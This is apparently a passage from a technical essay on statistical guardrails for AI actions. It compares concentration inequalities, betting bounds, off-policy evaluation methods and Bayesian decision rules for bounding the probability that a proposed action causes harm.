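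Choosing the best bet after seeing the draws would normally be cheating. However, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, describe a recent result that permits it in one case. If the draws are independent and their number is fixed, the gambler may use whichever constant bet would have done best, with no correction to the limit of 1/δ. This makes the betting bound easy to compute in the example. It is the larger value of m that solves

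n [ p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) ] = ln(1/δ),

where p is the share of dangerous draws and r is m/b. The bound is 0.0076 with 100 draws and 0.0050 with 1,000. It nearly matches Bernstein's inequality without needing to know the variance. For two-valued data like this, the same formula follows from a sharper inequality in Hoeffding's original paper, which is less famous than the simple one.

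### When no draw is harmful

If no draw is harmful, the estimate and the sample variance are both zero, but μ may still be positive.

The right bound in this case follows from a short argument. Weighted harm is at most b, so its mean can be at most b times the probability that a draw is harmful. That probability is therefore at least μ/b, and n draws are all harmless with probability at most (1 − μ/b)ⁿ. If μ were above

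b (1 − δ^(1/n)),

a sample with no harmful draw would have a probability below δ. This expression is therefore a valid upper bound. No method with the same guarantee can give a lower one, because weighted harm might take only the values 0 and b, and for any smaller mean an all-zero sample would occur more than δ of the time. A gambler who stakes the maximum on every draw obtains the same bound, since each harmless draw multiplies wealth by b/(b − m).

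At δ = 0.05, the bound is roughly 3b/n, because ln 20 is about 3. With 100 harmless draws in the running example, it is 0.0012, compared with 0.0035 for the empirical Bernstein bound and 0.0049 for Hoeffding's.

For the ten-draw case from the start of the example, the formula gives a bound of 0.0104 when all ten draws are harmless. This is just above the threshold, so the guardrail refuses even though its estimate is zero. An eleventh harmless draw would lower the bound to 0.0095. The more dangerous deletion, with a μ of 0.012, has a ceiling of 0.12, and ten harmless draws give a bound of 0.031, so the guardrail refuses that one too.

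### Sharper bounds from 2026

The no-harm bound is a special case of a method for all bounded data. Gaffke proposed the underlying test in 2005, but its validity remained a conjecture until Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026. Ming and colleagues explain how to turn the test into an upper bound. The procedure adds one extra value, equal to the ceiling, to the n values of weighted harm. It then averages the n + 1 values using random weights that add up to 1, with every set of weights equally likely. The upper bound is the level that this random average stays below with probability 1 − δ.

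The imaginary value represents harm that the sample may have missed. If all the real draws are zero, only the imaginary value contributes, and the bound is b(1 − δ^(1/n)). If weighted harm takes only the values 0 and b, the method gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, the standard exact bound for a proportion. In the running example, the bound is 0.0065 with 100 draws and 0.0047 with 1,000.

Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, compares Gaffke's method with eight others on samples of up to 30 draws, each taking one of three known values. Of the methods that kept their guarantee, Gaffke's gave the shortest intervals, 17% to 20% shorter than those of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. Abraham's algorithm computes an interval in less than a millisecond for any sample size, so a guardrail could run it for every action. Ming and colleagues prove that Gaffke's method is not the best possible, but with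 more than two draws their improvements affect only exceptional samples.

Gaffke's method requires independent draws. A sampler that learns during the search violates this assumption because its earlier draws influence later ones. Betting bounds still apply if the ceiling holds for every draw and the guardrail calculates each weight from the distribution used for that draw, so that each weighted draw has mean μ given the earlier ones.

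Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, improve the bets for this setting. In the earlier example, the gambler finished with about 1,400 units but needed only 20. Their gambler bets less as wealth approaches the target, bets more when few draws remain, and stops on reaching the target. With many independent draws, the resulting margin at δ = 0.05 approaches 1.64 standard errors, the same as the usual normal approximation, compared with 2.45 for the best constant bet. In their simulations, the new bound was competitive with Gaffke's. A randomised version was tighter still, but it could lead two guardrails with identical draws to different decisions.

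The table collects the upper bounds for the typical sample.

| Method | Must know | Bound with 100 draws | Bound with 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | ceiling | 0.0089 | 0.0055 |
| Bernstein | ceiling and true variance | 0.0073 | 0.0050 |
| Empirical Bernstein | ceiling | 0.0108 | 0.0054 |
| Cantelli | true variance | 0.0092 | 0.0057 |
| Cantelli with d₂ | true d₂ | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Betting, best constant bet | ceiling | 0.0076 | 0.0050 |
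| Gaffke | ceiling | 0.0065 | 0.0047 |

A guardrail should use one of these methods, chosen before drawing samples. If it computed several bounds and used the lowest, that bound would fall below the true harm probability whenever any of them did, and the error rate could exceed δ. It could safely use the lower of two bounds if each had an error rate of at most δ/2.

The real error rate is often well below δ. For the earlier deletion with a μ of 0.012, Gaffke's bound with 100 draws allows the action only if three or fewer draws are dangerous, which happens less than 1% of the time. Hoeffding's bound never allows it, because its margin alone is 0.0147.

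### Normal approximations and the bootstrap

Most statistical software would instead add 1.64 estimated standard errors to the estimate, because the average of many draws is approximately normally distributed by the central limit theorem. This gives 0.0060 with 100 draws and 0.0046 with 1,000, lower than any bound in the table.

The normal approximation is poor for small samples of rare events. In the running example, the normal bound falls below μ about 35% of the time with ten draws, 12% with 100 and 6% with 1,000, although the intended rate is 5%. A sample with too few dangerous draws understates both μ and the standard error, so the margin is smallest when the estimate is furthest below μ.

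Abraham searched more than 3,000 distributions over three values for the ones on which each method did worst. In the worst case, the usual 95% interval contained the true mean only 31% of the time with 30 draws and only 6% of the time with five. Student's t, the usual correction for small samples, did no better. Gaffke's interval contained the true mean at least 95% of the time on every distribution searched.

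The bootstrap doesn't assume a normal distribution. It draws n values from the sample, with replacement, and averages them. After repeating this perhaps 2,000 times, it uses the 95th percentile of the averages as the upper bound. The method assumes that the sample resembles the distribution it came from, which becomes true as n grows but may be badly wrong for a small sample.

Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, measured how well this works in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. They used data collected under one decision rule to compute 95% lower bounds on the performance of another. The tasks were driving an underpowered car up a hill and steering around cliffs. They repeated the calculation 400 times for the first task and 100 times for the second, and counted how often the bound was wrong.

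The error rates were generally near the allowed 5%, and for two of the methods in the car task they were much lower. With only two recorded runs, every method's error rate could exceed 5%. Preliminary tests also gave overconfident bounds until the researchers rescaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1. Hanna and colleagues call bootstrap bounds "semi-safe" because they approximate the error rate without limiting it. They still recommend concentration inequalities when safety requires a strict guarantee and there is enough data. Earlier work by Thomas and colleagues found that the bootstrap needed roughly a tenth as much data.

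These results do not carry over well to a guardrail meant to catch rare harm. If no draw in the sample is harmful, every resample also contains only zeros, so the bootstrap bound is zero. With ten draws, the deletion with a μ of 0.012 would therefore pass at least 35% of the time, which is the same problem that arises without a bound.

### How much depends on the ceiling

So far the guardrail has used the exact ceiling on weighted harm. If the only known ceiling is 0.4, ten times the true maximum, Hoeffding's margin becomes ten times larger. With 1,000 draws, the Hoeffding bound rises from 0.0055 to 0.0195 and the guardrail refuses. The empirical Bernstein bound rises from 0.0054 to 0.0085, and Gaffke's only from 0.0047 to about 0.0054. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives the same reason for preferring betting to Hoeffding's inequality with weighted data: with betting, the ceiling does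 not multiply the whole margin. A designer who is unsure of the ceiling can therefore choose a cautious value without loosening the bound much, provided that the method adapts to the variance and there are enough draws.

The guarantee no longer holds if the ceiling is too low. The billing hypothesis has a weighted harm of 200, but about 90% of samples of 1,000 draws miss it, and those samples are consistent with a ceiling of 0.04. With that ceiling, Hoeffding's bound is about 0.0055 and Gaffke's is about 0.0047, both below μ, which is 0.024. The guardrail therefore allows the deletion, and the error rate is about 90% instead of the nominal 5%.

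With the correct ceiling of 200, Hoeffding's margin is 7.7, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Gaffke's bound is about 0.6, close to 3b/n. With that bound the guardrail correctly refuses, but under the same ceiling it would also refuse almost every safe action. The ceiling must come from knowledge of the sampler, such as a guarantee that it draws every harmful hypothesis at least a certain fraction as often as the posterior would. Some betting methods, including one in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022), need no ceiling on the weights, but they bound the mean from above by weighting the absence of harm, 1 − h, instead of harm.

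## Reversing the bounds of off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation means judging a new decision rule from data gathered under an old one. For example, a company might want to estimate how many clicks a new rule for choosing advertisements would get before deploying it. The company can take its records of the old rule's choices and customers' responses, and weight each record by the probability of the recorded choices under the new rule divided by their probability under the old one. The weighted average of the recorded rewards, here clicks, estimates the new rule's average reward.

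These are the guardrail's importance weights in another setting. The old rule corresponds to the skewed sampler, the new rule to the posterior, and the reward to the harm probability. Researchers in this field often face huge weights with no useful upper limit, the case where the bounds in the previous section fail, so it makes sense to borrow their methods. But most of these methods guard against overestimating the reward, while a guardrail must avoid underestimating the harm probability.

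### Lower bounds on reward

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) computes a lower bound on the new rule's average reward that holds with a chosen probability. Each record is a run of many decisions, and its weight is the product of one ratio per decision, so weights can become very large. One test used a simplified car-on-a-hill task with 20 decisions per run. The weighted return, which is the run's total reward rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplied by its weight, could in principle exceed a billion. The largest value in 100,000 runs was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

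Thomas and colleagues replace every weighted return X with Y = min(X, c), where c is a cut-off fixed in advance. Clipping can only lower the average, so a number below the mean of Y is also below the mean of X. Applying the empirical Bernstein inequality to Y gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

mean reward ≥ average of Y − √( 2Vₙ ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Vₙ is the sample variance of Y. The cut-off has taken the place of the ceiling. A large c makes the last term large, while a small c removes too much of the reward.

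The guarantee would not hold if the same data served both to choose c and to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside a twentieth of the runs, use them to predict which c will give the highest bound, and compute the bound from the rest. In the car task, the best cut-off was around 100. They compared four 95% lower bounds on the average return:

| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
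| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Clipped empirical Bernstein | 0.154 |

The first two are useless because the return can't be negative. Anderson's method sorts the sample and moves a small share of the probability, here about 0.4%, from the largest observed values to zero. It depends on the largest value observed rather than the largest possible, but it requires all the data to come from a single old rule.

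The second test used a simulator of advertising on a large company's website, built from real data. The old rule earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. With two million simulated visitors, the clipped bound was 0.077, which showed at 95% confidence that the new rule was better. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. Two million visitors is modest for a website that gets hundreds of thousands a day, but Hanna and colleagues consider the method impractical for robotics, where data is scarce.

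The new rule may also make choices that the old one never made. The data contain nothing about those choices, so the weighted average leaves out any reward they would bring. Rewards are never negative here, so the omission can only lower the average, and Thomas and colleagues show that their bound stays valid.

### The same steps applied to harm

Clipping, choices missing from the data, and large values that happen not to occur in the sample all tend to make the weighted average too low. This makes people slower to adopt a new rule when the average measures reward, but it makes a guardrail more likely to allow a dangerous action when the average measures harm.

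If the guardrail in the billing-system example clips weighted harm at 1, the billing hypothesis's value falls from 200 to 1. The sampler draws that hypothesis once in 10,000 times, so the mean of the clipped values is 0.004 + 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0041, although μ is 0.024. With 100,000 draws, Hoeffding's bound on the clipped values is about 0.008, so the guardrail allows the deletion even though it has drawn the billing hypothesis about ten times. More draws don't correct the error, because the bound converges to 0.0041 instead of μ.

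Without a ceiling on weighted harm, no other way of treating it gives a better bound. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that the mean of an unrestricted quantity has no useful confidence bound, however large the sample.

Their argument also applies to the original running example. Consider any method that turns 1,000 values of weighted harm into an upper bound on μ with an error rate of 5%. Suppose half of the posterior moves from the harmless hypotheses to a new one that predicts certain harm, which the sampler draws once in a million times. This raises μ to 0.504, but the harmless hypotheses still have a weighted harm of 0 and the dangerous ones still have 0.04. The method therefore receives the same data as before unless the new hypothesis is drawn, which happens in only 0.1% of samples. Since the method may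 report a bound below 0.504 in at most 5% of samples from the new problem, it may do so in at most about 5.1% of samples from the original one. Moving more of the posterior brings μ close to 1, and the same reasoning applies. A method that keeps its guarantee must therefore nearly always report a bound close to 1, even for a safe action.

*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) works through the theorem with a focus on upper bounds for nonnegative quantities. The paper also covers methods that use the samples drawn so far to decide when to stop, so letting the guardrail keep sampling until it meets its stopping criterion doesn't avoid the theorem's limit.

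*Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* explains why even a large sample doesn't guarantee that a normal approximation is safe. For any single distribution, the error rate of the t-test approaches its nominal level as the sample grows, but the sample size needed depends on the distribution, which is unknown. For every sample size, there is some distribution on which the test errs as often as one likes. With 1,000 draws, a value that has a probability of about one in 10,000, and so usually goes unseen, is enough for an error rate of 90%, almost exactly as in the billing example. Romano and Wolf (2000) give Bahadur and Savage's result as their reason for assuming a known range when they construct confidence intervals for a mean.

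### Bounding the probability of no harm

The argument above works because the method uses only weighted harm. Moving half of the posterior away from the harmless hypotheses, which make up nine tenths of the draws, also halves their weights from about 1.11 to 0.55. A method that used those weights would detect the change immediately.

The guardrail can do this by estimating the probability that the action does no harm, 1 − μ. This is the mean of w(τ)(1 − h(τ)) under the sampler, provided that the sampler covers every hypothesis that leaves some chance of no harm. Suppose L is a lower confidence bound on that mean. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

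μ ≤ 1 − L.

The guardrail now needs a lower bound on the mean of a nonnegative quantity, which is the problem Thomas and colleagues solved. The method doesn't need a known upper limit on w(1 − h), because clipping w(1 − h) only lowers L and so raises the bound on harm.

Missed hypotheses also become safe to miss. If the sampler cannot draw some of them, the mean of w(1 − h) is

(1 − μ) − Σ π(τ)(1 − h(τ)), summed over the hypotheses it cannot draw.

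This is never more than 1 − μ, so L remains a valid lower bound. In effect, the guardrail counts any posterior probability the sampler misses as certain harm. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* calls the switch from rewards to one minus rewards a "mirroring trick" and credits its first use in off-policy evaluation to Thomas and colleagues.

The no-harm estimate is closely related to the ordinary one:

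1 − average of w(1 − h) = average of wh + (1 − average of w).

The last term is the shortfall in the average weight, described earlier as a clue to missing hypotheses. In a typical sample from the billing example, the average weight is 0.98 and the ordinary estimate is 0.004. The no-harm estimate of μ is therefore 0.004 + 0.02 = 0.024, the correct value, even though the sample doesn't contain the billing hypothesis. Drawing that hypothesis would make almost no difference to the estimate, since its weighted no-harm value is 200 × 0 = 0. The value of w(1 − h) is at most about 1.08, while weighted harm can reach 200. With 1,000 draws, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.066, and the guardrail refuses.

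### The price in draws

With 1,000 draws, the guardrail would also refuse the safe deletion in the original example. In that example, w(1 − h) is about 1.106 for a harmless hypothesis and 0.01 for a dangerous one, with a mean of 0.996. The margin is about 0.043, so the upper bound is 0.047 even though μ is 0.004.

With Hoeffding's inequality, getting the margin down to 0.006 now takes about 51,000 draws instead of 67, because the ceiling has risen from 0.04 to 1.106. Sampling from the posterior takes only 41,600, so skewing the sampler no longer reduces the number of draws.

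Bets help here as well. In the version from *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, the gambler tests a harm probability m by multiplying wealth at each draw by

1 + λ[ w(1 − h) − (1 − m) ],

with λ at least 0 and below 1/(1 − m). A large weight can only win money, so the game needs no maximum weight. With λ fixed at 0.053, the gambler can rule out harm probabilities of 0.01 and above after about 18,600 draws in a typical sample. A direct bet on weighted harm, with a trusted ceiling of 0.04, needs about 42.

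Most of the extra draws are needed because of the sampler. A dangerous draw contributes almost nothing to the no-harm average, so the no-harm estimate depends heavily on how many dangerous hypotheses are drawn. One more dangerous draw in a sample of 1,000 changes the direct estimate by 0.00004 but the no-harm estimate by 0.0011. If the sampler drew dangerous hypotheses 1% of the time instead of 10%, the betting bound would need about 1,900 draws. The ideal sampler for this bound draws hypotheses in proportion to π(τ)(1 − h(τ)), which is nearly the posterior when the action is fairly safe.

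A sampler designed to estimate harm as precisely as possible would give a very poor upper bound. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*, arrive at the same ideal sampler as Owen. In the running example, that sampler draws only dangerous hypotheses, so every no-harm value would be 0.001 and the upper bound on μ would be at least 0.999, however many draws the guardrail took.

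A less extreme sampler can have the same problem. Suppose it never draws a group of harmless hypotheses that together hold 1% of the posterior. The no-harm estimate then settles at 0.014 instead of the true harm probability of 0.004, which puts it above the threshold of 0.01, so the guardrail refuses the deletion forever. The guardrail can allow the deletion only if the hypotheses the sampler never draws hold at most 0.006 of the posterior. For a catastrophe with a threshold of one in a million, the sampler would have to cover all but a millionth of the posterior. Even if it drew from the posterior itself and no draw was harmful, it would need about three million draws to bring the bound down to one in a million.

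### When the posterior is known only up to a constant

The no-harm bound depends on knowing that the weights average 1. The guardrail can often compute only u(τ), the prior times the likelihood. This equals Zπ(τ), where the unknown constant Z is the sum of u over all hypotheses, or the total mass. The available weights are u(τ)/q(τ), and their mean is Z instead of 1.

The usual remedy is to divide the sum of weighted harm by the sum of the weights. This self-normalised estimate always lies between 0 and 1, so a single huge weight can't push it above 1. But it is biased, because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. With ten draws in the original example, its mean is about 0.0045, or 12% too high. With 1,000 draws in the billing example, its mean is about 0.021, which is too low. The bias eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but in the billing example this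 happens only after many more draws.

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derive a lower bound on reward from this estimate. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x), for any x of 2 or more,

mean reward ≥ B (estimate − ε) − √( x/(2n) ),

with negative values replaced by zero. An error rate of 0.05 corresponds to an x of about 3.7. The margin ε reflects how much the estimate would change if fresh draws replaced the existing ones, one at a time. The factor B, which is at most 1, corrects for bias and becomes smaller as the old and new rules diverge. The last term allows for the random mix of customers or situations in the data, which does not arise when a guardrail judges a single action.

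Kuzborskij and colleagues used the bound to choose among three candidate rules. On an artificial problem with 5,000 to 20,000 records, this method selected the best rule in every trial, while each competing method failed at least once. Choosing by the estimates alone did clearly worse on most of the eight real datasets. In a separate test of 100 repetitions, the bound never exceeded the true reward. An approximate method based on empirical likelihood came much closer to the true value, but when the permitted error rate was small, it was wrong more often than that rate allowed.

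This is again a lower bound, and a guardrail needs an upper one. Kuzborskij and colleagues remark that their inequality is symmetrical and should in principle also give an upper bound, but they do not derive one. The factor B also depends on the absolute scale of the weights. Doubling every weight leaves the estimate unchanged but doubles the quantity from which B is calculated, so a guardrail that doesn't know Z can't use B. They compute B and ε by repeatedly simulating new weights from the old rule. A guardrail that simulated weights from its own sampler would miss the same hypotheses again.

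A simpler approach is to bound the two parts of the total mass separately. The harmful mass is the sum of u(τ)h(τ), which equals Zμ, and the harmless mass is the sum of u(τ)(1 − h(τ)), which equals Z(1 − μ). Then

μ = harmful mass / (harmful mass + harmless mass).

This ratio rises with the harmful mass and falls with the harmless mass. So if U is an upper bound on the harmful mass, L is a lower bound on the harmless mass, and each has an error rate of δ/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ

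μ ≤ U / (U + L).

The constant appears in both the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. In the original example, Hoeffding's inequality gives a value of about 0.0060 for this bound with 1,000 draws, almost as low as the 0.0055 it gave with exact weights. About 132 draws are enough to bring the bound under the threshold. The large margin on the harmless mass matters little here because a 5% error in L changes the ratio by only about 5% of its value.

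A drawback is that U still requires a ceiling on weighted harm. If the sampler misses a harmful hypothesis, its mass appears in neither U nor L, and the ratio is computed as if the remaining hypotheses were the whole posterior. The next table compares the bounds with 51,000 draws, using Hoeffding's inequality throughout. In the last column, the sampler cannot draw the billing hypothesis, and the guardrail uses an assumed ceiling of 0.04 on weighted harm.

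| | Original example | Billing hypothesis never drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm probability, μ | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| Direct bound on weighted harm, constant known | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| U/(U + L), constant unknown | 0.0043 | 0.0044 |
| No-harm bound, constant known | just under 0.01 | 0.030 |

Only the no-harm bound separates the safe deletion from the dangerous one. The direct bound also needs the constant, but only to put weighted harm on the right scale. The no-harm bound uses it to account for the part of the posterior that the sampler has missed. If a guardrail that doesn't know the constant had an independent upper bound T on the total mass, it could recover this protection with

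μ ≤ 1 − L/T.

A loose T is of little use. In the original example, the harmless mass is 0.996 of the total, so even with unlimited draws the bound falls to 0.01 only if T is within about 0.6% of Z. The guardrail can't get T from its own draws, because Z is the mean of the unnormalised weights, and Bahadur and Savage proved that draws alone can't bound such a mean from above without a ceiling on the weights.

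One solution uses the prior, which, unlike the posterior, may have a known total of 1. If the guardrail has evaluated u for hypotheses that hold all but a fraction ρ of the prior, the remaining hypotheses can add at most ρ times the highest possible likelihood to the total of u. This bound works when ρ is tiny, but fails when many obscure hypotheses might explain the evidence far better than those the guardrail has examined, because the bound is then much larger than the total for the examined hypotheses.

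### Which way later bounds point

Some later methods bound the reward on both sides, but their assumptions can still matter more on one side than on the other. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) gives bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so a company can keep a new rule in reserve and adopt it as soon as the data favour it. The bounds come from a betting game in which a gambler makes two bets at each draw, one on the weighted reward and one on the weight, whose mean should be 1. The upper bound uses one minus the reward in place of the reward, as in the no-harm bound.

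The second bet can save many draws, because it cancels much of the noise from varying weights. In the guardrail's case, the useful bet is that weights will be low. A very large weight could ruin the gambler, so the size of the bet depends on the maximum weight. And if the sampler can't draw some hypotheses, the weights average less than 1 and the gambler makes money from the shortfall. The guardrail would then count missing hypotheses as evidence that the action is safe. Leaving out the second bet restores the protection but requires more draws.

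*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* reduces the noise differently and does not need a maximum weight. It subtracts a prediction of each reward and adds back the prediction's average under the new rule, capping the predictions to limit the gambler's possible loss. Computing that average for advertisements only requires summing over a short list of choices, but a guardrail requires averaging over the whole posterior, so the method helps there only if the prediction is simple enough for the average to be known.

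*Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) gives an "upper bound on the risk", where costs lie between −1 and 0 and −1 is the best outcome. This is therefore a lower bound on reward, whereas a guardrail needs an upper bound on harm. The same convention applies to the wider family of estimators the paper studies, including clipping, all of which move large weighted rewards toward zero. If harm replaced the cost and the sign were ignored, these estimators would shrink the largest weighted harms.

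The correct substitution is to set the cost to h − 1, which lies between −1 and 0 as required. Sakhi and colleagues' bound then becomes

μ ≤ 1 − (1/λ) [ exp( A − ln(1/δ)/n ) − 1 ],

where A is the average of ln(1 + λw(1 − h)) and λ is a positive number chosen in advance. The logarithm dampens large weights smoothly instead of cutting them off, and the bound needs no ceiling. It is in fact the betting bound with a constant bet, rearranged so that the guardrail can calculate it in one step. With λ set to 0.056, it reaches 0.01 after the same 18,600 draws as before.

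*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2025) extends the method to systems that are updated repeatedly, with a guarantee that covers every batch of data at once. This guarantee is also a lower bound on reward. The basic theorem uses a simpler and looser form of the bound, which would need about 180,000 draws to reach a margin of 0.006 in the running example. Haddouche and Sakhi attribute this to an error term that does not vanish even when the old rule is already the best possible. The bound is therefore very loose for a no-harm average, which is close to 1 for any action worth allowing. They also propose an adjusted estimator that learns faster under mild conditions.

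Recent work on learning new rules still mostly uses lower bounds. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) estimates the whole distribution of outcomes with a margin of error around it, and picks the rule with the highest lower bound. The margin is two-sided, so it could also give an upper bound on harm, provided that it remains valid when weights are large. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) minimises an upper bound on loss, but computes the loss from clipped weights. Its algorithm can measure only the variance after clipping, while its analysis of the clipping bias depends on the variance before clipping. That may be acceptable for finding a good rule over time, but a guardrail deciding on a single action would need a bound on the bias itself.

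Other methods predict the outcome of a single run instead of bounding the probability of harm. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) computes an interval that should contain the total reward of one future run. The old rule must have some chance of taking any action the new one might take, and errors in the estimated weights weaken the guarantee. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2025) strengthens this kind of guarantee so that it holds with high probability for the dataset at hand, instead of on average over datasets. But if the outcome is either harm or no harm, "no harm" is a correct 95% prediction whenever the harm probability is at most 5%, so the prediction is the same for the deletion with a μ of 0.004 and the one with a μ of 0.024.

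*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) avoids importance weights altogether. Its method searches a class of functions that predict the total future reward from each situation and choice. It keeps every function that is consistent with the data, within a margin for chance, and uses the highest and lowest average rewards they predict as upper and lower bounds. This requires no knowledge of the old rule, but the guarantee depends on the true function belonging to the class that the designer chose. A guardrail built this way would avoid the risk of missing a hypothesis while sampling, but would risk having left it out from the start.

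## Treating the estimate's error in a Bayesian way

A concentration inequality treats μ as fixed and the draws as random. A Bayesian approach instead treats the draws as fixed, because the guardrail has already observed them, and represents uncertainty about μ with a probability distribution. In principle, the evidence, the prior and the action determine μ exactly, but μ is still uncertain because the guardrail cannot compute the whole sum. This distribution over μ is separate from the posterior π, which is a distribution over hypotheses.

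In the simplest case, the guardrail uses ordinary draws, each of which takes a hypothesis from the posterior and simulates an outcome that is harmful with probability h(τ). Over both steps the chance of a harmful outcome is μ, so each draw is like a toss of a biased coin. Statisticians usually describe belief about such a probability with a Beta(α, β) distribution. After n draws with k harmful outcomes, this becomes Beta(α + k, β + n − k), with mean (α + k)/(α + β + n). α and β therefore work like counts of harmful and harmless outcomes seen before the draws.

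In the running example, 100 such draws contain no harm about 67% of the time. Suppose the guardrail starts with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), under which every value of μ is equally likely. After 100 harmless draws, the posterior is Beta(1, 101). Its mean is 1/102, or 0.0098, and its 95% quantile, the value that μ is below with 95% probability, is 0.029. With a threshold of 0.01, the guardrail allows the deletion if it uses the mean and refuses it if it uses the quantile.

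### When only the mean matters

Which rule is right depends on what the guardrail loses by being wrong. Suppose the harm costs L, and refusing the action costs K whatever would have happened. If the guardrail knew μ, the expected loss from allowing the action would be μL. Since it does not, it averages over its belief, and the average of μL is L times the average of μ. Allowing the action is therefore at least as good as refusing when

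E[μ] ≤ K/L,

where E[μ] is the mean of the belief. The right-hand side is the harm threshold C, so a C of 0.01 means that the harm is 100 times as costly as a refusal. The spread of the belief has dropped out. A guardrail that is certain μ is 0.0098 should decide in the same way as one with the Beta(1, 101) belief, because on either belief the action causes harm with probability 0.98%.

This holds however bad the harm is. A single action either causes the harm or doesn't, so the expected loss is proportional to the probability of harm. People who fear a catastrophe more can raise L, which lowers C, but they have no reason to also add a margin for the spread.

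Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, derives the general version, in which an agent that maximises average utility needs only the posterior predictive distribution. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from practice. Early drafts put a bootstrap interval around a decision's expected utility, but the author removed it. The author argues that if expected utility needed an interval, so would every other statistic used for decisions, and the demand for intervals would never end.

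However, the guardrail's usual estimate is the average of its draws, not E[μ]. After 100 harmless draws, that average is zero, while E[μ] is 0.0098 because many positive values of μ are consistent with those draws. Simeone warns against using a raw average in place of the expected value. Even with large samples, the true result is worse than the raw average about half the time. When harm is rare, it can be worse far more often, as in the billing-system example.

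The averaging also has to use probabilities rather than log-odds. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the guardrail takes the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), subtracts the log-odds of harm if the system abstains, and compares the result with a threshold. Setting the threshold on this scale is harmless, but averaging log-odds can underestimate the probability of harm. If μ is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.1, its mean is 0.05, five times the threshold of 0.01. Averaging the two log-odds and converting back gives 0.0033, so the guardrail would allow the action.

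### When the spread matters

Suppose instead that the loss comes from exceeding C. A law or safety policy might forbid actions with a harm probability above 1%, and hold the operator responsible for a breach whether or not any harm follows. Let allowing an action with μ above C cost A, and refusing an action with μ at or below C cost B. If p is the probability that μ is above C, allowing has an expected loss of pA and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − p)B. Allowing is at least as good when

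p ≤ B/(A + B).

If a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the right-hand side is 0.05, and the condition is the same as requiring the 95% quantile to be at most C. With the Beta(1, 101) belief, p is 0.99¹⁰¹, or 36%, so the guardrail refuses.

The mean rule is sometimes more cautious than the quantile rule. Suppose the guardrail assigns 97% probability to μ being zero and 3% to μ being 0.8. The 95% quantile is zero, so the quantile rule allows the action. The mean is 0.024, so the mean rule refuses it. Simeone makes the same criticism of value-at-risk, the corresponding quantile for losses, which limits how often failures occur but not how severe they are. Conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst 5% of cases, corrects this. It is 0.48 for this belief and 0.039 for Beta(1, 101).

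The spread also matters if the guardrail can postpone its decision. With L = 1, K = 0.01 and the Beta(1, 101) belief, allowing the deletion now has an expected loss of 0.0098. If the guardrail first takes another 100 draws, it will allow the deletion if at most one of them is harmful and refuse otherwise. The probability of refusal is then 25%, and the expected loss falls to 0.0074. The extra draws are therefore worth up to 0.0024, about a quarter of the loss from a refusal. If μ were known to be 0.0098, extra draws would be worth nothing because they couldn't change the decision.

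Asking a human works in a similar way. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) simulates 1,000 decisions by a robot that is unsure what a person wants and can do nothing, act immediately or defer to the person. The robot has to approximate its posterior, and the paper compares four methods. One keeps only the best-fitting preferences, so it has no measure of uncertainty. The other three keep a distribution and led to fairly similar decisions, though the most accurate one came closest to the optimal choices. A rough measure of the spread may therefore be enough for deciding when to defer.

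Finally, many actions may share the same estimation error. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 similar deletions, all with the same unknown μ. The expected number of harms is about ten whether μ is known to be 0.0098 or has a Beta(1, 101) distribution. But the chance of more than 20 harms is about 0.1% if μ is known and 13% if it has the Beta distribution. If 20 failures together would be much more than twice as bad as ten, the guardrail should take the spread of μ's distribution into account.

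### How much the prior decides

After 100 harmless draws, the decision still depends heavily on the prior.

| Prior | Prior mean | Mean after the draws | 95% quantile | Probability that μ > 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.0053 | 2% |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.5 | 0.0098 | 0.029 | 36% |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.045 | 72% |

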